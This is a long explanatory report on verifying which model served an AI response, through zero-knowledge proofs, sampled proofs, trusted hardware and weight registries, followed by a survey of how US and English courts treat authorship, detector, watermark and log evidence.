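Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model. According to Solberg, it proves runs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. A batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens takes 223 seconds on one H100 chip, with a proof of about 18.8 MB per request. By default, however, each proof checks only one output token, the one with the highest probability. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so it can't yet prove the varied replies that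 chatbots usually give.

Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because a proof needs arithmetic with unambiguous rounding. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.8%, and the original scored 83.2%. The proof is useful only if the customer is using the integer version. A proof made later with that version can't show what the original did in an earlier run.

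*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove this restriction by proving responses from unmodified serving software, including its usual number formats and random sampling. So far, the only complete proof is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it took 450 seconds.

Proving is still slow. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version of the original on fast commercial-grade software. But auditors don't need a proof of every response. At the 90-fold figure, proving one response in a thousand would add about 9% to the computing time.

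Requiring proofs for randomly chosen responses would also catch partial substitution much better than statistical audits. If a cheaper model answers 10% of requests, 44 responses chosen at random will include at least one of its answers 99% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{44}$). The provider can't prove that the claimed model produced that answer, unless the two models happened to produce the same text. API-TAIL usually missed this rate of substitution in its 200-request audits of short Qwen answers. The comparison assumes that the provider can't predict which responses the auditor will choose, and that the auditor treats a refusal as a failure.

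### Proving a random part of the computation

Another way to reduce the computation that proofs require is to prove only part of each run. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a model's computation into chunks, roughly two per layer. The provider first commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks. A random draw then determines which chunks it has to prove. The chunks that handle the prompt and the answer always need a proof.

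This let them handle Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. In one run, the provider committed to all 163 chunks and proved five, the two fixed ones and three random ones. That took 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 TB of memory. The proof was only 4.34 MiB and took 46.3 seconds to check.

The saving comes at the expense of certainty. If $b$ of the $M$ randomly selectable chunks are false and the auditor draws $s$ of them, the audit misses all the false ones with probability

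$$q = \frac{\binom{M-b}{s}}{\binom{M}{s}}.$$

| False chunks out of 161 | Random chunks proved | Chance that the audit misses the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 98.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 20 | 33.7% |
| 80 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 161 | 3 | 0% |

The low detection rate in the top row applies to a provider that computes nearly everything correctly and falsifies one step. A provider that ran a cheaper model throughout would normally have false chunks everywhere, as in the bottom row, and checking three random chunks would expose it. To limit the substitution to one chunk, it would have to compute the rest with the advertised weights, which would use up most of the savings. Sampled proofs are therefore much better at catching a provider that cuts costs than one that runs the right model but tampers with a particular answer. It would take 37 separate audits to have a 50% chance of catching a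 single false chunk, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

The random draw has to come from outside the provider. If the provider's own software derives the draw from the commitments, the provider can keep changing the false values until the draw doesn't select them. On the small model GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With only a 1% chance of success per attempt, the provider would need about 100 attempts on average, which would take 1.25 seconds. Lim and Yong therefore require a separate service to record one set of commitments before anybody reveals the random number.

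Some designs need even less computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds by revealing randomly chosen parts of a committed computation, but their method gives a weaker guarantee. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that committing to a Llama 2 model's activations and proving selected ones adds 0.97% to the provider's running time. The verifier doesn't have to rerun the model, but its chance of catching a wrong output depends on which layers it checks. The paper also states that the commitment checks alone don't establish where an output came from.

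### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV are two examples, and some graphics processors offer similar protection. The model runs normally inside this area, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software it loaded, so nobody has to produce a mathematical proof of the computation.

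The chip does this through attestation. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software inside. It signs the hash together with a fresh number from the customer, so that the provider can't replay an old statement. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of software that somebody has inspected.

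That identifies the software but not necessarily the weights, which it usually loads from a separate file. The inspected software must therefore hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in a signed statement. To connect an answer to those weights, it must also sign the answer together with a hash of the prompt, using a key that never leaves the protected area. Without these steps, even a genuine attestation doesn't show which model wrote a text.

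The overhead comes mainly from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the protected area. The slowdown depends on the hardware and on how much data moves, but it is far smaller than the overhead of the proofs described above. Attestation can also cover ordinary floating-point models and random sampling, which most proof systems can't yet handle.

Attestation requires customers to trust the manufacturer's design, its handling of keys and the inspection of the software. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, exploit bugs in its protected mode, or tamper with the memory and wiring around it. Alves and colleagues include timing attacks among the threats to their system. Anyone who extracts a signing key can produce false attestations that look genuine. The provider, which attestation is supposed to constrain, usually keeps the machines in its own building and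 so has the best opportunity to attack them physically.

These weaknesses matter more for old incidents. If researchers break a type of chip in 2028, a 2026 attestation from that type of chip becomes harder to rely on, because an attacker may have known the attack earlier. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft. A cryptographic proof depends on mathematical assumptions instead, and anyone can check it years later.

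### Prototypes and early services

Most of these systems are still prototypes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times that of inference. The published results are for Meta's model, so they don't show the overhead of proving a response from Claude. Lim and Yong tested their audits only in a simulated service, with security parameters suitable for measuring speed but not for real use.

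Companies have begun to offer zero-knowledge proofs commercially. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a company called Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 and said it had made such proofs practical. Attestable describes its measurements, made on one H100 chip, as alpha results. Its system handles at most 16,000 tokens and, like Sable and FlashProve, requires integer arithmetic for the model's main calculations.

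Token-DiFR is closest to everyday use because it works with unmodified vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. It has already been tried on several companies' endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero.

### Registering which weights a name stands for

Recomputation, proofs and attestation all connect an output to particular weights. They can't show that those weights are "Claude Fable 5.2" or "GPT-6 Astra", because a product name isn't part of the computation. Somebody has to keep a register that links each name to a commitment, with the dates when the link applied.

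This is fairly easy for an open model, because anyone can download the weights, convert them with the published program and recompute the commitment. It therefore hardly matters who runs the register. Solberg's one firm condition is that the server under test must not supply the entry, since it could then register whatever model it was running.

Lim and Yong point out that an entry must specify not only the weights but also the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rules for choosing tokens, and other parts of the model and software that affect the output. Their work also shows why the conversion to integers matters. An early integer version of the small model TinyLlama produced nonsense because it stored some internal values at only 12 bits, yet a proof of that version could still have been valid. Storing those values at about 24 bits fixed the problem, and the repaired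 version matched the original's most likely token about 85% of the time. A register should therefore publish such comparisons so that customers know how closely the proven model resembles the original.

A register run by the developer of a closed model would protect customers against resellers and cloud hosts, but not against the developer. An auditor, regulator or standards body could run it instead. A tamper-evident public log would offer some protection even if the developer wrote the entries, because every customer would see the same commitments.

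The developer would have to publish a commitment that hides its weights, enough about the model's structure for others to check proofs, and a new register entry for every version or quantised variant it serves. Song notes that even a proof designed to hide the weights can reveal a model's approximate dimensions. If a safety filter sometimes passes requests to a second model, the developer would have to register both models and label each response with the commitment that applied. If the developer chose recomputation instead of proofs, the verifier would need the weights, or supervised access to them, as well as the seeds and any hidden prompts.

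A developer could still defeat the system by sending its best model to outside evaluators and registering a cheaper one under the same name. Every customer's proof would pass, because the cheaper model did produce the answers. The evaluators could prevent this by demanding proofs for their own test responses and publishing the commitment with their results. Customers could then check that their answers came from the weights the evaluators had tested.

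## How courts have treated authorship evidence

A judge decides whether a jury will hear an identification, and the method's measured accuracy doesn't settle that decision. Judges have admitted untested methods and limited what experienced experts could say. No reported ruling appears to have decided which language model wrote a text, or whether a watermark detection is admissible. The closest precedents are disputes over human authors, in which American courts have usually let linguists point out similarities but have disagreed about letting them name the writer.

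### The American tests

Federal courts once followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector. Under Frye, scientific evidence is admissible only if specialists in the field generally accept the method. Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, lists Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states that still use this test.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check the reliability of scientific evidence themselves. It suggested five questions:

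1. Can researchers test the method, and have they done so?
2. Has it gone through peer review and publication?
3. What is its known or potential error rate?
4. Do standards control how analysts use it?
5. Do specialists generally accept it?

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience. It also let judges decide which of the five questions suit the field, so a judge can admit testimony from a linguist who has never measured an error rate.

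Federal Rule of Evidence 702 turns these decisions into requirements. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on enough facts and on reliable methods. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that each requirement is more likely than not met. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method, so an expert who uses a sound method still can't overstate the conclusion. According to *Judging Firearms Evidence*, the rules committee made the 2023 change because of concern about the quality of federal rulings on forensic evidence.

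A separate provision, Rule 403, lets a judge exclude even reliable evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

### Similarities without a name

Courts considered writing style, mostly in handwriting cases, long before linguists testified about it. Shim (2022), in *Forensic Linguistics*, traces the history back to 1901, when the Supreme Court refused to let witnesses support an opinion on handwriting with their knowledge of a man's style of composition. In 1976, a federal appeals court treated spelling as no less identifying than the way someone crosses a "t". That same year, a California judge excluded expert evidence that Patricia Hearst, the kidnapped newspaper heiress, had not composed certain statements, because the field, psycholinguistics, was not generally accepted.

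Sources disagree about how the first case about computer analysis of style, *United States v. Clifford*, dealt with that analysis. Russell Clifford was charged with having a threatening communication delivered by post in December 1980 (Simmons, 1982). The government had a linguist who had used computer programs to compare the threatening letters with Clifford's own correspondence. Selznick writes that the trial court rejected this analysis as "insufficiently advanced". But Bassler (2000), in *United States v. Van Wyk*, records that the government never offered the testimony, because it accepted that such analysis was then useful only for investigation. In 1983 the appeals court reversed the trial judge and let the jury compare the letters for itself. *Clifford* therefore supports showing jurors the texts, but it is poor authority on what an expert may say about them.

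The court in *Van Wyk* dealt directly with the expert, James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber case. The government called him in its case against Roy Van Wyk, who was accused of sending threats to several women. Fitzgerald read 22 letters and sorted them by whether Van Wyk was their known author and whether they were typed or handwritten. He then colour-coded their spelling, punctuation, threats and unusual phrases. Two other law enforcement officers reviewed the results, but nobody outside the FBI did.

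| What Fitzgerald offered | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities between the letters, and how often he had seen each habit | Admitted | His experience could help jurors compare the texts |
| An opinion that Van Wyk wrote all the disputed letters | Excluded | No known error rate, recognised standard or meaningful peer review |
| Conclusions from Van Wyk's history and the choice of victims | Excluded | Evidence of bad character in another form |

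Bassler saw that the last item was circular. Fitzgerald was in effect using Van Wyk's role as the aggressor to argue that he was the author, but the jury had to decide whether his authorship showed that he was the aggressor. On the second item, Bassler followed recent rulings on handwriting evidence and worried that jurors would give an FBI expert's conclusion more weight than the method deserved.

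Under this compromise, jurors still need to know how rare a habit is to judge what a similarity is worth, but Fitzgerald's sense of that rarity was no better tested than his conclusion. *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification* (Chaski, 2013) gives an example from the case. Fitzgerald treated the spelling "don;t" as a distinctive marker, but it appeared only in the typed letters, while the handwritten ones had "don't". Chaski explains it as a typical slip by a novice typist who failed to press the shift key. She is a linguist who promotes a rival, computational method, but her point holds anyway, because only a sample of comparable typed letters could show how rare the slip was.

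Ten years later, Fitzgerald was back in court over three written communications in a Utah prosecution, *U.S. v. Zajac* (Waddoups, 2010). By then he had a master's degree in linguistics. Judge Waddoups heard four days of evidence about his method. According to Shim, the judge found Fitzgerald qualified and accepted that experience could support his method, but again limited him to describing similarities.

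### Later rulings, and how many there are

Other courts have gone further. The table lists the six rulings since *Van Wyk* in which, according to Selznick, a judge considered linguistic testimony about authorship on its merits.

| Case | Linguistic evidence | What the court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011) | Comparisons by a stylistic expert for the prosecution and a computational one for the defence | Both comparisons |
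| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (California, 2012) | Opinion that a dead person had not written a letter | The opinion |
| *People v. Coleman* (Illinois, 2014) | Similarities between known and disputed texts | The similarities, without an author's name, and a rebuttal expert on the differences |
| *Dutcher v. Bold Films* (federal, 2019) | Stylistic analysis | Testimony without restrictions |
| *In re Masters* (California, 2019) | Opinion that a prisoner had probably not written incriminating documents | The opinion |
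| *Kleiman v. Wright* (federal, 2020) | Opinion linking disputed documents to the defendant's known writing | The opinion |

In *Kleiman*, the judge let the linguist Robert Leonard testify that the disputed documents were consistent with the defendant's language. Shim reports that the judge acknowledged a "robust debate" among academics about the best methods, but left it for the jury to weigh. That reasoning is less secure now, because the committee that drafted the 2023 amendment criticised courts for leaving juries to weigh questions about an expert's factual basis and application of a method when the judge should settle them first.

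Published counts give only a rough idea of how often courts admit such evidence. In 2002 the researchers Peter Tiersma and Lawrence Solan found more than a hundred published opinions involving language experts, but only two, *Clifford* and *Van Wyk*, concerned authorship. Selznick counts eleven later decisions on authors or speakers. She writes that eight concerned authors, but her footnote lists nine. Six of the nine are in the table. In two others, courts excluded the evidence for reasons unrelated to the method, and the last involved a written declaration. Her list omits *Zajac*. Adding it to those six gives seven rulings on testimony. Courts allowed only comparisons in three of them and allowed more in the other four.

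*The Admission of Expert Linguistic Evidence in Cases of Disputed Authorship* (McMenamin, 2006) cites a much larger number of decisions, over 60, in which courts admitted evidence of writing style from experts who weren't linguists. Their evidence included margins, abbreviations and typing habits as well as wording. None of these counts can be used to calculate an admission rate, because most trial rulings are never published.

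The published record misses much, including some admissibility hearings on Chaski's own testimony. Selznick notes that she has described three, in Washington, Maryland and Georgia between 1997 and 2008, after which judges let her testify. Her method counts grammatical structures and punctuation, and she had tested it on texts of known authorship. The hearings are useful examples of courts accepting a computational method, but the account is Chaski's own, and three successes don't show how often judges excluded such evidence.

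### Warrants and written declarations

Linguistic evidence can also matter before trial, when the legal threshold is lower. To search Theodore Kaczynski's cabin in 1996, the FBI needed only probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence there. Its warrant application compared the Unabomber's 35,000-word manifesto with writings that Kaczynski's brother had handed over. Both contained an unusual version of a proverb, in which people can't "eat" their cake and "have it too".

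Kaczynski's lawyers asked the court to suppress what the search had found. They filed a supporting affidavit by the linguist Robin Lakoff, who criticised the FBI's comparison. The judge refused in 1997, and Kaczynski pleaded guilty in January 1998, so no judge decided whether a jury could have heard either side's linguists.

Mikros cites the case as an example of how a combination of ordinary expressions can identify a writer. Twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the manifesto to Kaczynski's writing. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard later found that millions of web pages contained at least one of the twelve, but the only pages containing all of them were copies of the manifesto. This result is less striking than it looks, because a very long text has more chances to include all twelve than an ordinary web page does. A fair comparison would use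 other long political essays.

In *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg*, Paul Ceglia claimed a large share of Facebook and produced emails in which Mark Zuckerberg appeared to acknowledge the deal. Zuckerberg's side submitted a declaration by Gerald McMenamin, a specialist in forensic stylistics, who concluded that Zuckerberg had probably not written the emails. No jury heard this evidence, but a magistrate judge relied on it in 2013 in recommending how to resolve the case, and the court later dismissed Ceglia's claim as a fraud. Ainsworth and Juola note that McMenamin's conclusions were controversial among forensic linguists. The dismissal doesn't show that his conclusions were right, because the court also had computer files showing an earlier contract that never mentioned Facebook.

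### England and Wales

In English criminal courts, which have no equivalent of *Daubert*, a judge admits expert evidence if it is relevant, comes from a qualified person, goes beyond what jurors would know and is reliable enough to put before them. In 2011 the Law Commission proposed a statutory reliability test. The government declined to enact it, but practice directions issued in 2014 gave judges a similar list of factors, such as the quality of the data, the validity of the method and the margin of uncertainty.

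In the early 1990s, defence teams offered CUSUM graphs to show that police had inserted words into confessions. Courts heard this evidence before independent researchers had exposed the method's flaws. It could still be reasonable to suspect that officers had tampered with a statement, even when the graph proved nothing.

The Bentley appeal used better evidence for the same purpose. Derek Bentley was hanged in 1953 for his part in the murder of a policeman. Police had testified that he dictated his statement without prompting. For the appeal, Coulthard examined the word "then", which appeared ten times in the 582-word statement. The word appeared once in a 930-word sample of ordinary witness statements and 29 times in a 2,270-word sample of police statements. Bentley's statement also used "I then" three times, a word order that Coulthard found only once in every 165,000 words of recorded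 speech.

These figures suggested that officers had helped to compose the statement, but could not show which officer had contributed or which sentences were affected. The first two samples were small, and recorded conversation differs from a formal statement, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the general pattern. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1998, mainly because the trial judge's summing-up had been unfair, so the decision is not a ruling that the linguistic method was reliable.

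### Whether authorship analysis can meet the standard

Ainsworth and Juola argue that computational authorship analysis can satisfy the *Daubert* standard better than many established forensic techniques. They apply the criteria of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which concluded in 2016 that experience and professional standards can't substitute for measured accuracy. The council severely criticised bite-mark comparison and other techniques, but didn't examine authorship analysis.

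Part of their argument is that analysts can check each other's measurements of text. Two analysts counting how often "the" appears on a page will get the same number, even though they can disagree about whether a bruise shows a tooth mark. The other side's expert can also rerun the same program on the same documents, because counting words doesn't use up the evidence as a chemical test on a bloodstain may.

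They also point to open competitions in which the organisers withhold the answers. In 2013, 18 teams attempted 30 English problems, deciding in each whether two sets of text shared an author. Guessing would have scored 50%. Eight teams reached at least 70%, two reached 80%, and a combination of all the entries reached 86.7%. A year later, 11 of 13 entrants beat the 2013 winner on essays and all 13 beat it on novels.

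The competitions show that the methods work and that researchers can measure their errors, but they don't establish whether the error rates are low enough for a criminal trial. A team that got 24 of 30 problems right might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 92%, and the problems came from computer science textbooks rather than threats. Patrick Juola is an authorship analyst and has an interest in courts accepting such work. Grant would require error rates for a written procedure on each type of case.

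In his best-known case, in 2013, Juola tested whether J.K. Rowling had written a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. He compared it with one novel each by Rowling and three other British women, looking at word lengths, word pairs, four-character fragments and the 100 most common words. On each of these four measures, he eliminated all but the two closest matches. Only Rowling remained after all four, and she admitted writing the book.

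Ainsworth and Juola describe the four measures as independent. If they were, an unconnected author would have a 1 in 2 chance of surviving each one and a 1 in 16 chance of surviving all four. But all four measure the same words, and a writer who favours short words will also have unusual word pairs and fragments, so the true chance is probably higher than 1 in 16. The test also could not identify a fifth author.

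Every such calculation depends on a reference population. Ainsworth and Juola use Google's collection of digitised books to show that "stand in line" is more than thirty times as common as "stand on line". "On line" would therefore be a valuable clue in a national search, but much less useful if all the suspects came from New York, where people commonly say it.

Shim objects, more basically, that linguists have no agreed theory of individual language and no settled list of features to count, and that many lack statistical training. She suspects that counting makes an unproven idea look rigorous. Selznick answers, much as Ainsworth and Juola do, that courts don't need a writing style to be unique when the list of suspects is short. About forty million people have the blood type AB-negative, but finding it at a crime scene is strong evidence if only one of three suspects has it.

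Both kinds of expert can be challenged for bias, because even a computational analyst has to choose what to count. The risk was clear in *Van Wyk*, where Fitzgerald knew a great deal about the defendant and the victims when he judged which spellings mattered.

Selznick proposes that judges apply the *Daubert* questions to computational linguists and looser questions, about experience and care, to stylistic linguists. Selznick trained in forensic linguistics and thanks Fitzgerald for comments on the article. The proposal is consistent with *Kumho Tire*, but judges would be putting the harder questions about error to the experts who have measured their errors. Selznick also concedes that there seem to be no studies comparing stylistic linguists with laypeople. Until such studies exist, the limit in *Van Wyk* is easier to defend than the freedom allowed in *Dutcher*.

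### Applying the tests to a model's style

Tools that attribute text to AI models do well on several of the *Daubert* questions. Researchers can test them on unlimited text of known origin, and have published the results. It is harder to apply a published error rate to a particular case. ATLAS, for example, was almost always right about the model family under familiar conditions, but wrong about one text in four when the version, subject and instructions were all new. An expert who quoted only the better figure for an anonymous post would risk having the testimony excluded under the amended Rule 702. In *Frye* states, methods published this year face a separate problem, because few specialists have had time to accept them.

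The *Van Wyk* compromise may not be available for neural classifiers either. Fitzgerald could show jurors a misspelling that appeared in two letters and let them draw their own conclusion, but a neural classifier often produces only a name and a score. If the judge excludes the name, the expert may have nothing else to show the jury.

Mikros advises experts to limit their claims to particular model versions and to keep their benchmarks current. He also expects chatbots to affect ordinary authorship cases, since a defence lawyer can now suggest that one wrote the disputed message. Experts would then have to compare three possible authors: the suspect, another person, and a model prompted by either.

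Mikros doubts that current AI detectors, which assess only whether a machine wrote something, meet the federal standard. He cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged many English essays by Chinese students, and one flagged nearly 98% of them. Detectors have improved since then, but an error rate measured on native speakers is still weak evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag an accused person who learned English as an adult.

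Courts have considered cases involving AI detectors without ruling on whether the detectors are scientifically reliable. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order a school to lift a pupil's punishment for using AI in a history project. The teacher had used detection software, and the document's revision history also showed that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes on the project, while classmates had spent hours. The case concerned school discipline, so the court did not decide whether a jury could hear such evidence.

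### Fingerprint audits and watermarks

An audit of an endpoint is easier to defend than an opinion about style because the auditor can give the other side the questions, answers and calculation, and can run the same test on endpoints whose model is known. The raw responses are worth saving with timestamps if litigation is expected, because the endpoint may have changed before the opposing expert can repeat the audit.

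*Daubert* also requires evidence to fit the disputed fact. Weekly audits in October would fit a claim that a reseller supplied a cheaper model that month, but would be a poor fit for a claim about one harmful answer, since an endpoint that passes an audit may still send some requests to a different model. Under the official comments on Rule 702, judges can also consider whether the expert has ruled out obvious alternative explanations. Alternative explanations for a failed audit include a hidden system prompt, a changed setting and an update by the developer.

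ArentFox Schiff concludes that a watermark could become part of the record in a dispute over authorship, but doesn't establish how much weight a court should give it. A detector's statistics suit *Daubert* well in principle, but the provider holds the key needed to reproduce them, so an opponent can't check the result independently.

A court could deal with this by appointing a neutral expert to send the provider a mixture of marked and unmarked passages without saying which is which. The unmarked ones should resemble the disputed text. If 300 of them produced no false detections, the expert could say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate for such text was below about 1%. The key would stay secret. Detecting the watermark in the disputed text would still be evidence only that the provider's system had chosen some of the words, not of who asked for them or what that person later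 changed.

### Results offered without an expert

A party may try to show a jury a detector's result without calling an expert. The federal rules committee proposed Rule 707 to address this. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony under Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee took public comments on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

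Some judges have acted without a new rule. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered testimony from a damages expert who had checked his figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but couldn't recall what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot the same question on three computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a Frye hearing on it. An expert who asked a chatbot which model wrote a text would meet the same objections.

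Federal judges also have new, nonbinding guidance in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, dated 2025, which includes a chapter on AI. Dellefave (2026), in *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI*, highlights the manual's description of judges as "AI gatekeepers" who will apply the existing rules on relevance, prejudice and expert testimony. He expects disputes over access to algorithms and training data to affect which evidence courts admit.

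### Provider logs

A log entry naming the model avoids most arguments about inferring the model from the output, but the party offering the entry must authenticate it. Rule 901 sets a low threshold. The party needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the entry is what the party says it is. One accepted way to meet this threshold is to describe the system that made the entry and show that it produces accurate results.

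Two provisions added to the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2017 let a written certificate replace a live witness in authenticating electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a provider's log of model calls. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which a qualified person can usually certify by showing that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side must get notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

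Suppose a travel company wants to prove that a particular model sent its software the command to cancel a booking. An engineer at the provider could certify under Rule 902(13) how the system records the model for each request, and an examiner could certify the copied file under Rule 902(14). If the company bought access through a reseller and has only the reseller's log, a certificate would authenticate that log but would not establish which model the provider ran.

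The opponent can also raise other objections to an authenticated entry. If an employee wrote the entry, the company must usually show that it was a routine business record made at about the time of the event. An entry generated by software is generally not hearsay, because no person made the statement, but the opponent can still argue that the software was wrong. A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the copy, so it doesn't rebut that argument.

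English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This proved dangerous in the Post Office scandal, when prosecutors used records from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. The defendants had little means of finding the faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. A customer disputing an AI provider's log would face a similar difficulty, because the provider holds both the log and the information needed to challenge it.
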